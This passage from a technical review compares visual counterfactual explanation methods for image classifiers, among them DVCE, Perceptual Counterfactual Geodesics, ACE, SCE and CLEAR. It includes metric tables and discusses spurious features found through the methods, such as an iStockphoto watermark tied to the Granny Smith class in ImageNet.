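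Väth and colleagues replaced the ordinary classifier with a randomly weighted AlexNet, which had not learned any image classes. They ran DVCE on it with and without the cone projection and tested the resulting images on a group of other ImageNet classifiers. These classifiers detected features of the target class, which Väth and colleagues attributed to the robust network. DVCE can therefore add features that could not have come from the classifier it is meant to explain.

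However, the random network assigned none of these pictures to the target class, so a user who checked validity would have discarded them all. The experiment shows where visible features can come from, but not how often they mislead in a valid counterfactual of a trained classifier.

Augustin and colleagues combined three ordinary classifiers with three robust ones and found that changing the robust classifier altered the pictures about as little as changing the random seed. This rules out a strong dependence on one particular robust classifier. But all three robust classifiers had learned the same ImageNet classes and undergone the same kind of fine-tuning, so they may contribute the same features.

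When the target was "Granny Smith", an apple variety, the robust ResNet-50's own counterfactuals contained text, a spurious feature. The counterfactuals for the Swin and ConvNeXt did not, although the same ResNet-50 had guided them. At least in this case, the ordinary classifier influenced which of the robust network's features appeared.

None of these experiments tests the worry directly. One could train an ordinary classifier to depend on a known mark, such as a coloured square, and guide the search with a robust classifier that ignores it. If DVCE then drew a convincing animal but left out the square, the explanation would be wrong. One could also remove the faint part of the change from a finished counterfactual and check whether the ordinary classifier still chooses the target class.

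### Comparison with two other methods

To measure realism, Augustin and colleagues devised a cross-over FID, which prevents a method from scoring well by leaving photographs unchanged. They divided the ImageNet classes into two halves so that related classes fell in both, and gave each test photograph a related target class from the other half. For each half, they then computed the FID between the counterfactuals with targets in that half and training photographs of that half's classes only. The score is the average of the two FIDs.

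Under this scheme, unchanged photographs get a poor score of 41.5 because they still belong to the wrong half. However, a method's score would worsen only slightly if a cougar that should have become a cheetah looked like some other class in the right half instead.

The three methods in the comparison were DVCE, the l_1.5 search with a budget of 150 (three times the standard one), and Blended Diffusion, adapted so that it could change the entire image:

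| Measure | DVCE | l_1.5 search | Blended Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-over FID | 17.6 | 25.6 | 27.9 |
| Mean confidence in the target | 0.932 | 0.945 | 0.825 |
| Average l_1.5 distance | 293 | 139 | 722 |
| Average l_2 distance | 48 | 26 | 108 |

DVCE produces the most realistic pictures and reaches almost the same confidence as the l_1.5 search, but it changes the photographs about twice as much. Some of that extra change may have little to do with the target class, since a diffusion model redraws textures all over the picture.

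The l_1.5 search works only on robust classifiers, so Augustin and colleagues explained the robust ResNet-50 with all three methods and left out the cone projection. The table therefore shows that a diffusion model improves the counterfactuals of a robust classifier, but it doesn't measure the effect of the projection, which ordinary classifiers need.

The same limit applies to the user study. Twenty researchers in machine learning and related fields, none of whom worked on VCEs, compared the three methods' results for 44 cases. They answered the same three questions as the 18 researchers who had rated the l_1, l_1.5 and l_2 counterfactuals.

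| Judgement | DVCE | l_1.5 search | Blended Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningful features | 62.0% | 48.4% | 38.7% |
| Realistic | 34.7% | 24.6% | 52.2% |
| Subtle, yet understandable | 45.0% | 50.6% | 31.0% |

DVCE clearly did best on meaningful features, but participants found its pictures realistic only about a third of the time. Blended Diffusion came out well ahead on realism despite having the worst FID. Augustin and colleagues explain that participants rated realism regardless of whether the picture showed the target class. For example, Blended Diffusion left a picture of a siamang (a kind of gibbon) practically unchanged when it was supposed to turn the animal into a gorilla. The result was realistic to 80% of participants but meaningful to only 20%.

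That explains some of the discrepancy, but DVCE's own pictures can still look unnatural. The paper acknowledges that they can be blurry and that the method struggles when the original differs greatly from the target. It also describes how the Blended Diffusion settings were chosen in two incompatible ways, once as a single setting for all images and once as the most confident result out of six, so the exact size of DVCE's lead is uncertain.

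### Borrowing the distance instead

Perceptual Counterfactual Geodesics (PCG), a method by Zaher and colleagues, searches for a counterfactual by changing the latent code z from which a generator g makes the image. It uses the robust network's hidden layers to measure how much the image has changed, but takes no gradient towards the target class from that network.

Let h_k(x) be the activations in layer k of the robust network, N_k their number, and J_k the matrix of their derivatives with respect to the pixels. The metric is

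G(x) = Σ_k (1/N_k) · J_kᵀ J_k

For a small change δ, this gives a squared length of

δᵀ G(x) δ ≈ Σ_k (1/N_k) · ‖h_k(x + δ) − h_k(x)‖²

The squared length is the average squared change of the activations in each layer, summed over the layers. If all 1,000 activations in one layer change by 0.1 and all 10 in another change by 0.2, the squared length is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. Dividing by N_k keeps large layers from dominating the sum.

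PCG doesn't search for a single image. It builds a path of codes z_0, z_1, …, z_T from the original to the counterfactual, usually with T = 10, and keeps the path's energy low:

E = (T/2) · Σ_i Σ_k (1/N_k) · ‖h_k(g(z_(i+1))) − h_k(g(z_i))‖²

Because the differences are squared, the energy is lower when the steps are even. Covering a feature distance of 1 in two steps of 0.5 gives a sum of squares of 0.5, whereas steps of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.82. A path with the lowest energy between two points is a geodesic, the curved-space counterpart of a straight line.

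The search has two phases. To turn a cat into a dog, the program encodes the cat photograph and an arbitrary dog photograph and draws a straight line between the two codes. It then adjusts the codes along the line for 200 steps to lower the energy, keeping both ends fixed. The pictures along the resulting path change gradually from the cat to that particular dog.

In the second phase, the dog's end of the path can move. For 300 steps, the program minimises

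E + λ · L(g(z_T), target)

where L is the ordinary classifier's loss. The energy pulls the end of the path towards the cat, and the loss keeps it in the class "dog". The weight λ starts at 0.0001 and grows fivefold every 50 steps. At the same intervals, the program looks for the point on the path that is closest to the cat but already counts as a dog, makes it the new end, and fills in the shortened path with new points.

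When the weight λ grew from 0.0001, 95% of the counterfactuals were still in the target class at the end, compared with only 37% when it stayed fixed at that value. The choice of dog matters much less. When Zaher and colleagues ran the search 15 times per cat with different dogs, the counterfactuals differed from each other only about a fifth as much as random pictures of dogs do.

### What the robust distance achieves

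Zaher and colleagues tested PCG on animal faces, human faces and plant leaves. They compared it with four methods that also search a generator's latent codes. VSGD follows the classifier's gradient without any distance term, and REVISE adds a pixel distance. RSGD and RSGD-C adjust each step to the curvature of the generator's images, measured in pixels for RSGD and in the ordinary classifier's features for RSGD-C. These are the results for animal faces:

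| Method | FID | Robust FID | Perceptual distance (LPIPS) | Semantic margin | Decision changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVISE | 18.5 | 50.1 | 0.85 | −0.48 | 98% |
| VSGD | 23.5 | 46.7 | 0.93 | −0.14 | 92% |
| RSGD | 12.9 | 37.8 | 0.61 | 0.03 | 96% |
| RSGD-C | 12.7 | 28.3 | 0.59 | 0.05 | 94% |
| PCG | 8.3 | 9.1 | 0.24 | 0.74 | 95% |

Robust FID is FID computed with a robust network's features. The semantic margin, also computed with robust features, is positive if a counterfactual lies closer to training images of the target class than to images of other classes. All five methods change the decision about equally often, so the table mainly shows differences in how they change it. REVISE had a smaller pixel l_2 distance than PCG, but most of its images were adversarial examples.

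Several of these scores favour PCG by design, because they measure what its search minimises. Zaher and colleagues reduced the overlap by using one robust network for the search and another for the evaluation, but both were adversarially trained on photographs. The ordinary FID and LPIPS scores also favour PCG, so its whole advantage is unlikely to come from the choice of measure. The size of the advantage is less certain, because the paper gives PCG a semantic margin of 0.74 in one table and 0.42 in another for what appears to be the same configuration.

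The paper's explanation of the improvement is doubtful. It states that the metric makes distances large along adversarial directions, but the formula implies distances close to zero along the faintest ones, because a robust network's activations barely change there. The more plausible benefit is that a small distance reliably indicates that two pictures look alike. A picture that keeps nearly the same robust features has to keep its visible pose, colours and outline, while ordinary features can stay similar even when the picture changes visibly. Starting from a real photograph of a dog probably also helps PCG avoid adversarial examples.

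If robust features are so useful, one could also make the classifier itself robust and use a simpler search. Zaher and colleagues tried this as a control, with VSGD on a classifier fine-tuned from the same robust ResNet-50 that supplies PCG's distance:

| Search | Classifier explained | FID | Robust FID | LPIPS | Alignment with robust features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSGD | Ordinary | 25.4 | 39.7 | 0.89 | 0.17 |
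| VSGD | Robust | 13.2 | 16.6 | 0.41 | 0.74 |
| PCG | Ordinary | 8.5 | 9.4 | 0.23 | 0.89 |

The last column gives the share of the overall change, measured in robust features, that follows directions available to the generator. Making the classifier robust closed about three quarters of the gap in both FID scores, even though VSGD has no distance term. VSGD's counterfactuals still differed more from the original animal and had irregular fur or misshapen ears. PCG did better on every measure while explaining an ordinary classifier, which is the case users care about.

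The control doesn't show how much of PCG's lead comes from the robust distance, because PCG also uses a path and starts from a real image of the target class. Running PCG with an ordinary network's features in the distance would separate the effect of the robust distance from the other two. Zaher and colleagues compared the two distances for paths between fixed photographs and found smoother transitions with the robust one, but they judged those by eye and didn't compare the finished counterfactuals each distance produces.

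A robust distance also only approximates human vision. Reznik and colleagues recount an earlier experiment in which Golan and colleagues searched pixel by pixel for images that two classifiers of digits or CIFAR-10 pictures labelled differently. When only one classifier was robust, people tended to agree with it, but they often couldn't recognise anything in the image when both were. PCG's generator should prevent the worst of these cases by restricting the search to plausible pictures.

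PCG raises its own question about faithfulness. The dog's features come from the generator and from the photograph at the far end of the path. The ordinary classifier directly affects only that end, by limiting how far the picture can return towards the cat. If the classifier relies on ears alone, the counterfactual may still have a dog's muzzle, because the generator rarely draws a dog's ears without one. The semantic margin can't detect this error and may even give it a higher score. A counterfactual that faithfully revealed a classifier's reliance on the background would leave the cat looking like a cat, and so would score badly.

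DVCE needs a robust classifier trained to recognize the target class, which Farid and colleagues consider a serious obstacle when the training data are private. PCG needs only general robust features, and the same ImageNet-trained network worked for animals, human faces and leaves. But PCG does need a good generator for each kind of image. Training one took about 140 hours on an H100, a high-end graphics processor, and each counterfactual then took 3.4 minutes. Zaher and colleagues tested PCG only on narrow collections of this sort, whereas DVCE has produced counterfactuals for classes from across ImageNet.

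## Methods that do without a robust classifier

DVCE and Perceptual Counterfactual Geodesics explain ordinary classifiers, but both use a robust network to do so. Several other methods produce legible counterfactuals rather than noise without any robust network, so legibility does not require one. Something else in these methods must keep the search away from faint patterns, and in most of them it is a generative model. One method adds a smoothed copy of the classifier, trained partly on adversarial examples.

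### A denoising pass in front of the classifier

Jeanneret and colleagues first tried to steer a diffusion model directly with DiME, which adds noise to the photograph and uses the classifier's gradient to guide each denoising step. DVCE estimates the clean image in a single step, whereas DiME fully denoises the current image each time before passing it to the classifier. Guo, Christensen and colleagues (2026) point out in *MaskDiME* that the number of denoising operations therefore grows with the square of the number of steps. A run with 60 steps takes about 1,800 operations.

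Their next method, ACE (Adversarial Counterfactual Explanations), returns to the plain adversarial attack but puts a filter F between the image and the classifier:

minimise L(F(x′), t) + λ · d(x, x′)

L is the classification loss for the target class t, and d is the l_1 or l_2 distance. The filter F adds a little noise to the image and then removes it with a diffusion model. For CelebA, a collection of small portrait photographs, F uses only 5 of 50 noise steps, so the face stays the same. The search takes 50 PGD steps, and each gradient passes back through all of F to the pixels.

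For example, suppose the target score rises by 3 for each unit of a faint pattern and by 1 for each unit of a visible smile. An l_2 step then puts three times as much change into the pattern as into the smile. If the filter lets through 10% of the pattern and 90% of the smile, the score rises by 0.3 per unit of pattern and 0.9 per unit of smile, so the step now puts three times as much change into the smile as into the pattern.

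The filter is thus a defence against adversarial attacks, placed in front of the classifier. The classifier's weights never change, so it is as fragile as before on its own, but it is more robust with the filter, and the search attacks the two together. The method therefore still relies on robustness, which it gets from preprocessing. This preserves the classifier's accuracy, because users can run the classifier without the filter. However, the filter can erase evidence that the classifier uses.

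The result of this search still contains artefacts and unnecessary changes, for instance to the hair when the target is a smile. ACE compares it with the original photograph, marks the pixels that changed most, widens the marked area slightly, and redraws the picture. At every denoising step of this redrawing, it pastes a noisy copy of the original outside the marked area:

x_t ← m · x_t + (1 − m) · (original with noise of level t)

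The mask m is 1 where changes may stay and 0 elsewhere. The final image matches the original outside the mask, and the diffusion model blends the new features inside the mask into their surroundings. For smiles, this reduced the average number of changed facial attributes from 3.48 to 2.94.

Some of the changes seem tailored to the filter. When Jeanneret and colleagues denoised the search results in finer steps than the search had used, the share that reached the target class fell from almost 100% to 93%. They had expected a drop, because the search had optimised the images for the coarser steps.

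### ACE compared with DiME

To reduce FID's bias towards unchanged photographs, Jeanneret and colleagues introduced split FID (sFID). They divide the photographs at random into halves, make counterfactuals from one half, and compute their FID against the other. They repeat this ten times and average the results. No counterfactual is compared with its own original, but a method that changes nothing would still do well, because untouched photographs from one half resemble those in the other.

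These are the CelebA results, with the l_1 version of ACE:

| Measure | Smile: DiME | Smile: ACE | Age: DiME | Age: ACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FID | 3.17 | 1.27 | 4.15 | 1.45 |
| sFID | 4.89 | 3.97 | 5.89 | 4.12 |
| Face similarity | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Attributes changed | 3.72 | 2.94 | 3.13 | 3.20 |

Face similarity compares how a face-recognition network encodes the two pictures, and a score of 1 means the encodings are identical. ACE does better than DiME on nearly every measure and runs 3.6 times faster. Jeanneret and colleagues write that ACE is better on all of them, but for age its l_1 version changes slightly more attributes than DiME does.

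They also report that at least 95% of ACE's counterfactuals reach the target class. Guo and colleagues list similar rates for the l_1 version on CelebA, but for the l_2 version the rates are only 84.3% for smiles and 77.5% for age. These rates matter for the comparison because a method can look more realistic if it fails to reach the target class in difficult cases.

### Realistic images that still exploit quirks

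A filter that keeps the image realistic doesn't rule out adversarial examples, since some of them are realistic too. Bender and colleagues attribute these to small irregularities in the classifier's response. Suppose a series of believable portraits changes gradually from a smile to a serious face, and the "smiling" score falls as 1 − 2s, where s is the position in the series from 0 to 1. The decision should change at s = 0.5, where the mouth looks neutral. But if the score has a narrow dip of depth 0.8 at s = 0.15, it drops there from 0.7 to −0.1. A search for the nearest image that changes the decision will stop at this dip and return a realistic portrait that is still smiling.

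Averaging the score over neighbouring portraits almost removes the dip. If the dip is 0.02 wide and the average covers a range of 0.2, the score at s = 0.15 falls only from 0.70 to 0.62. A search on the averaged score continues towards the portraits where the smile really disappears.

Averaging the gradient over many nearby images at every step would take too long. Bender and colleagues' method, the Smooth Counterfactual Explorer (SCE), instead trains a copy of the classifier to imitate its outputs. The training images include:

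- adversarial examples, so that the copy reacts less to small, deliberately chosen changes.
- MixUp images, which blend two photographs and their desired outputs in the same proportion.

The training also uses label smoothing, which makes the target outputs slightly less certain, and the copy has smoother activation functions than the original. The search then follows the copy's gradient through a diffusion model, much as in ACE, and restores unchanged regions after every step. It stops when the original classifier changes its decision.

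SCE makes its copy of the classifier robust with a method close to adversarial training. Unlike the helper in DVCE, the copy learns from the original classifier's predictions, including its mistakes, so it should pick up a spurious feature that the original relies on. But the robust training also makes the copy ignore faint patterns, so it can't be used to reveal them.

### The non-adversarial rate

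To detect flips that depend on a quirk, Bender and colleagues train another copy from a different random starting point. The non-adversarial rate is the share of successful counterfactuals that change this copy's decision as well:

non-adversarial rate = flips that also occur in the copy / all flips

Four methods were tested on Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images labelled benign or malignant. In the subset used, the label was correlated with the hospital that supplied the image. FastDiME, in the table below, is a faster version of DiME that estimates the clean image in a single step. The table's last column is the product of the first two.

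| Method | Attempts that flip the decision | Non-adversarial rate | Flips in both networks, per 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 56.5% | 29.2% | 16.5 |
| DiME | 93.0% | 44.6% | 41.5 |
| FastDiME | 77.5% | 60.0% | 46.5 |
| SCE | 53.0% | 100.0% | 53.0 |

SCE's perfect rate is less impressive because almost half of its attempts produce no counterfactual. It still produces the most flips that occur in both networks, but its lead over FastDiME is fairly small. On CelebA smiles, ACE does better on both measures, flipping 99% of decisions with a non-adversarial rate of 98.0%, compared with 81% and 92.6% for SCE. For blond hair, SCE does better, with 91% and 97.8%, compared with 51% and 80.4% for ACE. A diffusion filter alone is evidently enough for some decisions but not for others.

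The test probably favours SCE. SCE searches using one distilled copy of the classifier, and the test checks the result on another. If both copies were trained the same way, they may be similarly smooth and insensitive to the same patterns. A high rate also doesn't guarantee that people see the target class, since faint patterns can fool several networks, and a low rate may faithfully reflect a quirk of the original classifier.

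Bender and colleagues also measured usefulness more directly. A simulated user who knows the correct features looks at the counterfactuals and proposes corrections to the training data. The classifier is then retrained, and the gain is the share of its errors that disappear on test images without the spurious correlation. For example, an improvement from 60% to 90% accuracy is a gain of 75%. On Camelyon17, the gain was 22.0% with SCE, 16.3% with FastDiME and 7.0% with ACE, while DiME made the classifier slightly worse. Real users would recognise fewer of the flaws, but counterfactuals don't score higher on this test just because they look good.

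### Removing one part at a time

The clearest evidence on what SCE needs comes from Square, an artificial data set. Each image shows a square on a plain background, and the images differ only in the square's horizontal and vertical position, its brightness, and the brightness of the background. The label depends on the square's brightness, but bright squares usually come with bright backgrounds in the training images, and the classifier learned to use the background.

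| Version of SCE | Attempts that flip the decision | Non-adversarial rate | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 100.0% | 96.1% | 93.4% |
| Without the smoothed copy | 2.0% | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Without the diffusion model | 48.5% | 41.4% | 32.8% |

Without the smoothed copy, the search almost never found a counterfactual. Bender and colleagues explain that the other methods got stuck in local minima or on plateaus, where the classifier's output hardly changes. This is a different failure from returning noise, and it shows that the search needed a better gradient. The experiment removed the adversarial examples, MixUp, label smoothing and smoother activations all at once, so it doesn't show whether that gradient had to come from an adversarially trained network.

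The diffusion model did more to prevent adversarial flips. Without it, the search still followed a smoothed gradient, but most of the images that flipped the original classifier didn't flip the other copy. One likely reason is that the search stops when the original classifier flips, and an ordinary classifier may flip before anything meaningful has changed. A robust classifier doesn't flip so early.

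Results on one artificial data set can't establish that photographs need both parts. Changing the background of a Square image requires altering thousands of pixels together, which is unusually hard for a search that also tries to keep changes sparse. Without any smoothed copy, ACE flipped 3.4% of decisions on Square but 99% on CelebA smiles. The experiment shows that a diffusion model is sometimes not enough, but finding out how often that happens with photographs would take the same comparison on several real data sets.

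### Editing only part of the image

Other methods restrict the search to regions that matter to the classifier. *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (Luu, Le and colleagues, 2025) introduces ECED, which marks the pixels where a heat map of the current class exceeds a threshold. ECED then edits the image in the compressed representation of Stable Diffusion, a large text-to-image model. In each round, it denoises this representation, decodes it into a picture, computes the classifier's gradient, and prunes the gradient by setting it to zero outside the marked region.

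Pruning can't reverse the direction of the search. If u is the full gradient and v the pruned one, then

u · v = ‖v‖²

because the entries that survive are equal and the others contribute nothing. As long as something survives, the angle between u and v is below 90°, and a small enough step along v raises the target confidence. With u = (3, 4, 12) and the last entry removed, v = (3, 4, 0) and the angle is 67°. Such a step achieves only 38% of the increase that an equally long step along u would, so the search needs more rounds. Luu and colleagues see this as an advantage, since more of the classifier's gradient then accumulates in the region that people look at.

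On an ordinary ResNet-50, at least 98.5% of the counterfactuals reached the target class in each of three pairs of ImageNet classes. Each counterfactual took about 150 seconds. Pruning alone can't explain why the changes are legible, because an adversarial pattern can also fit inside a mask. The diffusion model has to suppress such patterns, and here it receives the name of the target class as text. Luu and colleagues object that the robust helper classifier in DVCE may obscure what the classifier being explained contributes. The same objection applies to their method, because Stable Diffusion can draw a cheetah's spots without the classifier.

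*FiRe* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses no text. It mixes the photograph with noise once, in the proportion 0.6 to 0.4, and then updates this noisy image up to 15 times without changing the noise level. In each round, a network called Pixel Mean Flow predicts the clean picture in one step, the classifier scores it, and the gradient passes back through the network to the noisy image. As in ACE, the classifier receives a denoised version of the image that the search changes. One mask records every region edited so far, and a second, softer mask limits which changes appear in the clean picture. The search stops when the classifier's confidence in the target class reaches 0.85.

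FiRe improves on MaskDiME, the best earlier method in the comparison, mainly in speed and sparsity. For CelebA smiles, it barely lowered FID, from 0.71 to 0.69, but reduced the number of changed attributes from 2.78 to 1.71. It made 1,000 counterfactuals in 6.4 minutes, about a third of MaskDiME's time, although it first needed a predictor trained for each data set, which took 8.5 to 20.4 hours on four high-end graphics processors. On chest X-rays, where the task was to remove a pacemaker, it lowered FID from 22.0 to 17.4. Zeng and colleagues did not test FiRe on ImageNet.

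In experiments with larger portraits, the FID was 19.1 without masks. FiRe's masks and adaptive step size together lowered it to 3.5, and stopping early lowered it further to 2.0. Some of this improvement is real, because the masks keep unnecessary changes out of the hair and background. But masks and early stopping also leave more of the photograph untouched, which by itself lowers FID.

### Reflecting the image in the classifier's own features

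Mirror-CFE, described by Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Looking in the Mirror*, starts inside the classifier. The last layer of a network assigns classes by a linear rule applied to a list of features z, so the boundary between two classes is flat in feature space. If w and b are the differences between the two classes' weights and biases, the method moves the features straight across the boundary:

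z_k = z − 2k · (w · z + b) / ‖w‖² · w

At k = 0.5 the features lie on the boundary, and at k = 1 they are the mirror image of the original features across it. (The published formula divides by ‖w‖ only once, which is correct only if w has length 1.) If the target logit starts 2 below the current class's logit, it is 0.4 above it at k = 0.6 and 2 above it at k = 1. If only these two classes are considered, the target confidence rises from 12% to 60% and then to 88%.

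A generator then turns the new features into a picture. When Chowdhury and colleagues trained the generator with an ordinary penalty on the distance from the original image, the original problem returned, and the generator learned to add invisible noise that produced the required decision. They replaced the penalty with one that keeps the ratios of pixel distances roughly equal to the ratios of feature distances. If the new features lie twice as far from those of a real target image as from the original's, the new picture must also be about twice as far from the target image as from the original. An almost unchanged copy of the original violates this rule because it is too close to the original.

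The new penalty only partly solved the problem. In the blood cell examples and most of the clothing examples, Chowdhury and colleagues still judged as adversarial the first image that changed the classifier's decision. Visible features of the target class appeared only closer to k = 1.

One automatic test for adversarial images is to blur each counterfactual and check whether the classifier still assigns it to the target class. On handwritten digits, 99% of Mirror-CFE's counterfactuals kept the target class, compared with 79% for C3LT, the best of the earlier methods. But the rate was also 99% for Mirror-CFE's first flips on images of clothing and blood cells, and for a plain PGD attack on the blood cells, so a change that still works after blurring evidently isn't always meaningful.

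Mirror-CFE comes closest to doing without robustness in any form, and its smallest changes also most clearly remain adversarial. The other methods show that the explained classifier does not have to be robust. They do not rule out the weaker claim that some part of the system must be insensitive to faint patterns, whether that is the classifier, a filter in front of it or a smoothed copy.

### How well the methods work on ImageNet

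A method that works on faces may fail on ImageNet, where a classifier has to distinguish 1,000 classes and may use an object's surroundings as evidence. Most of the comparisons use only three pairs of related classes and an ordinary ResNet-50. *CLEAR* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, October 2026) has the best result from 2026. The table lists each FID followed by the share of counterfactuals that reached the target class.

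| Method | Sorrel horse and zebra | Persian and Egyptian cat | Cougar and cheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | 222.9, 0% | 322.8, 0% | 268.2, 0% |
| ACE, l_2 | 67.7, 81% | 107.3, 97% | 74.1, 95% |
| ECED (Luu and colleagues) | 63.1, 98.5% | 44.3, 100% | 47.0, 100% |
| MaskDiME (2026) | 32.5, 99.7% | 36.2, 100% | 37.4, 100% |
| CLEAR (2026) | 24.3, 99.9% | 26.7, 100% | 21.6, 100% |
| Region constraint (2025) | 8.0, 94.7% | 23.0, 100% | 17.2, 100% |

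The last row shows the method from *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint*, which has the lowest FID for all three pairs. But CLEAR's counterfactuals resemble the original photographs more closely, and they flip more decisions between horses and zebras.

MaskDiME uses the same kind of guidance as DiME but succeeds where DiME fails completely. It estimates the clean image in one step, strengthens the gradient, and at each step changes only the pixels where the classifier's gradient is largest. Guo and colleagues tested these parts on CelebA. The stronger gradient alone flipped every decision but gave an FID of 15.9, which adding the masks lowered to 0.7. They warn that gradients on ImageNet are noisy and can misplace the mask.

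CLEAR measures how the classifier and the generator work together. Its generator, a flow-matching model, supplies a direction v that leads from a noisy image towards a realistic one, and the classifier supplies a direction u that leads towards the target class. If u points partly against v, CLEAR splits u into the opposing part and the part at right angles to v. It keeps the latter and weakens the former:

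û = u_⊥ + (1 − β) · u_∥, with β = −cos(u, v) / 0.5, but at most 1

Such conflicts were frequent for every pair of classes and became more frequent towards the end, although by then they were usually weak. CLEAR kept 83% to 89% of the opposing part on average, which by the formula corresponds to an angle of about 93° to 95°, so the two directions are nearly at right angles even in conflict. The generator rarely opposes the classifier strongly, but it also does little to help it.

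Weakening the opposing part is still worthwhile. For smiles on larger portraits, FID was 4.5 when CLEAR kept all of it and 2.2 when CLEAR weakened it with the formula. Removing it completely lowered the share of successful flips from 99.6% to 95.6%, so the opposing part contains some information needed to change the classifier's decision.

The figures for ImageNet come from several papers and aren't fully comparable. CLEAR's comparison gives DVCE an FID of 33.1 for horses and zebras, whereas Luu and colleagues measured 124.9 when they ran DVCE on a Swin transformer. Six classes are also a narrow test, and the animals in each pair have similar shapes, which suits methods that replace texture inside a mask.

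### Features that come from the generator

Chowdhury and colleagues criticise methods with separate generators for ignoring the classifier's own features and decision boundaries. Like the generator in Perceptual Counterfactual Geodesics, a diffusion model may add traits that usually accompany the one the classifier responds to. A sign of this appears in Jeanneret and colleagues' measurements, which include a score for how far the changes in facial attributes depart from the correlations in real portraits. For smiles, this score fell from 3.05 to 1.68 when the diffusion model redrew the search result without a mask, while the number of changed attributes stayed almost the same, going from 3.48 to 3.43. The faces became more coherent because the generator had adjusted attributes to fit each other, but a viewer can't tell which adjustments mattered to the classifier.

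The generator can also leave out a feature that the classifier uses. Bender and colleagues tested this on Square, where they knew the classifier relied mainly on the background. They compared how often the background changed in successful counterfactuals with how often it should have changed, given the classifier's reliance on it. A faithful method would score about 100%. SCE scored 103.9%, ACE 36.7%, FastDiME 7.4% and DiME 0.0%. DiME's successful counterfactuals therefore missed the main feature behind the classifier's decisions, even though DiME uses a diffusion model. On Camelyon17, SCE and FastDiME both scored about 65%, while ACE scored 12.8%.

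A generator gives users a realistic picture for the classifier they actually have, but they must treat each visible change as a hypothesis about what the classifier uses. A direct search on a robust classifier avoids this uncertainty, because every change comes from the gradient of the classifier under study. However, its pictures look less natural, and the classifier it explains is less accurate.

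Jeanneret and colleagues tested two such hypotheses by photographing people. ACE's counterfactuals suggested that a classifier associated frowning with being old, and high cheekbones and red cheeks with smiling. When they photographed one person before and after frowning, the classifier's decision changed from "young" to "old". The classifier also labelled someone with high cheekbones as smiling when they weren't, and red make-up on the cheeks raised its confidence. The photographs are too few to show how common these errors are, but they do show that the errors occur on real images, not only on generated ones.

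## What the explanations revealed in ImageNet and in retinal images

Boreiko and colleagues traced an odd detail in their ImageNet counterfactuals back to the training images, then checked whether it also misled other classifiers. Jeanneret and colleagues later did something similar when they tested their hypotheses by photographing people.

### A watermark on green apples

Boreiko and colleagues noticed text-like marks in l_1.5 counterfactuals they made with a robust ResNet-50 when the target class was "Granny Smith", the green apple. In one example, they started from a photograph of a bell pepper, which the network had recognised with a confidence of 0.95. The resulting counterfactual had a confidence of 0.94 for "Granny Smith" and contained new marks that resembled lettering.

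Almost none of the class's training images contained text, apart from watermarks, the faint names that photo agencies print across their pictures. Boreiko and colleagues therefore suspected the watermarks and checked the 1,300 training images by hand. They found 90 with watermarks, including 53 from the agency iStockphoto. Other ImageNet classes also contain watermarked pictures, but apparently none has such a large share from one agency.

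To test the idea, they added an imitation of the iStockphoto watermark to the test images. On the bell pepper, the watermark alone changed the robust network's decision to "Granny Smith", with a confidence of 0.65. They then compared three classifiers with and without the watermark. In the table, precision is the share of images labelled "Granny Smith" that show one, and recall is the share of images showing a Granny Smith that get that label.

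| Classifier | Accuracy, all classes | Precision, Granny Smith | Recall, Granny Smith |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | 57.5% → 50.4% | 61.1% → 43.8% | 73.3% → 70.0% |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 76.0% → 62.3% | 90.3% → 53.2% | 93.3% → 83.3% |
| Noisy Student EfficientNet (ordinary) | 86.6% → 84.1% | 90.3% → 68.3% | 93.3% → 93.3% |

The large falls in precision involve few images. The percentages fit a test set of about 30,000 images with 30 Granny Smiths. If that was the test set, adding the watermark raised the number of images wrongly labelled "Granny Smith" from 3 to 22 for the ordinary ResNet-50, from 3 to 13 for the EfficientNet and from 14 to 27 for the robust network.

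The watermark also increases errors more generally, because its lines resemble features of classes such as "bow", "safety pin" and "reel". The ordinary ResNet-50 made about 4,100 more errors with it. Spread evenly over 1,000 classes, these would have added about 4 false Granny Smiths, but the actual increase was 19. The EfficientNet gives clearer evidence of a specific link to Granny Smith, because it made only about 750 more errors, less than one per class, but 10 more false Granny Smiths. Boreiko and colleagues report precision only for Granny Smith, so readers can't compare it with precision for other classes unrelated to the watermark's lines.

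The EfficientNet was also trained on JFT-300M, a much larger private collection, which Boreiko and colleagues suggest contains the same watermarks. That may be true, but Noisy Student training also uses ImageNet's labelled photographs, and those alone could explain the result.

### Why the ordinary classifiers needed their own test

Few people would use such an inaccurate robust network, so the finding matters mainly because two ordinary classifiers had the same flaw. The watermark test did not need a counterfactual or a robust network, so its result holds even if robust and ordinary networks generally rely on different features.

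Without such a test, nobody could have assumed that the flaw would transfer, because adversarial training changes which cues a network uses. For example, Augustin and colleagues' Granny Smith counterfactuals for the ordinary Swin and ConvNeXt contained no text. Conversely, an ordinary classifier might rely on a faint pattern left by one type of camera that a robust network would ignore, so clean counterfactuals from a robust network don't show that an ordinary one is free of flaws.

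Boreiko and colleagues found two more spurious features in the same robust network. Counterfactuals for "white shark" very often contained grid-like structures, but those for "tiger shark" and "hammerhead" did not. Starting from the same photograph of a coral reef, the search towards "tiger shark" produced a shark coming in from the left, while the search towards "white shark" produced only a grid. Many of the white shark training images show parts of the cages that protect diving photographers, so adding a few bars was evidently an easier way to reach the class for this network than adding a shark.

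Some counterfactuals for "tench", a fish, gained human fingers or faces. Researchers already knew that many training images of this class show anglers holding up their catch. Boreiko and colleagues supported both findings with training images but didn't repeat the kind of test they had used for the watermark, so the evidence that ordinary classifiers share these flaws is weaker.

### Searching all of ImageNet

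Boreiko and colleagues came across these flaws while looking at pictures, and left an automatic search to later work. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) turned the idea into a procedure for all 1,000 classes. They call a spurious feature harmful if it is enough on its own to make the classifier predict the class. For example, a bird feeder is a harmful spurious feature if a classifier labels an image of one "hummingbird" when no bird is present.

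Their method starts from the last layer of a robust ResNet-50, which computes a class's logit by multiplying 2,048 features by the weights for that class and adding up the products. For each class, they apply principal component analysis to these products. This finds the directions in which the products vary most across the training images, and splits the logit into one contribution per direction:

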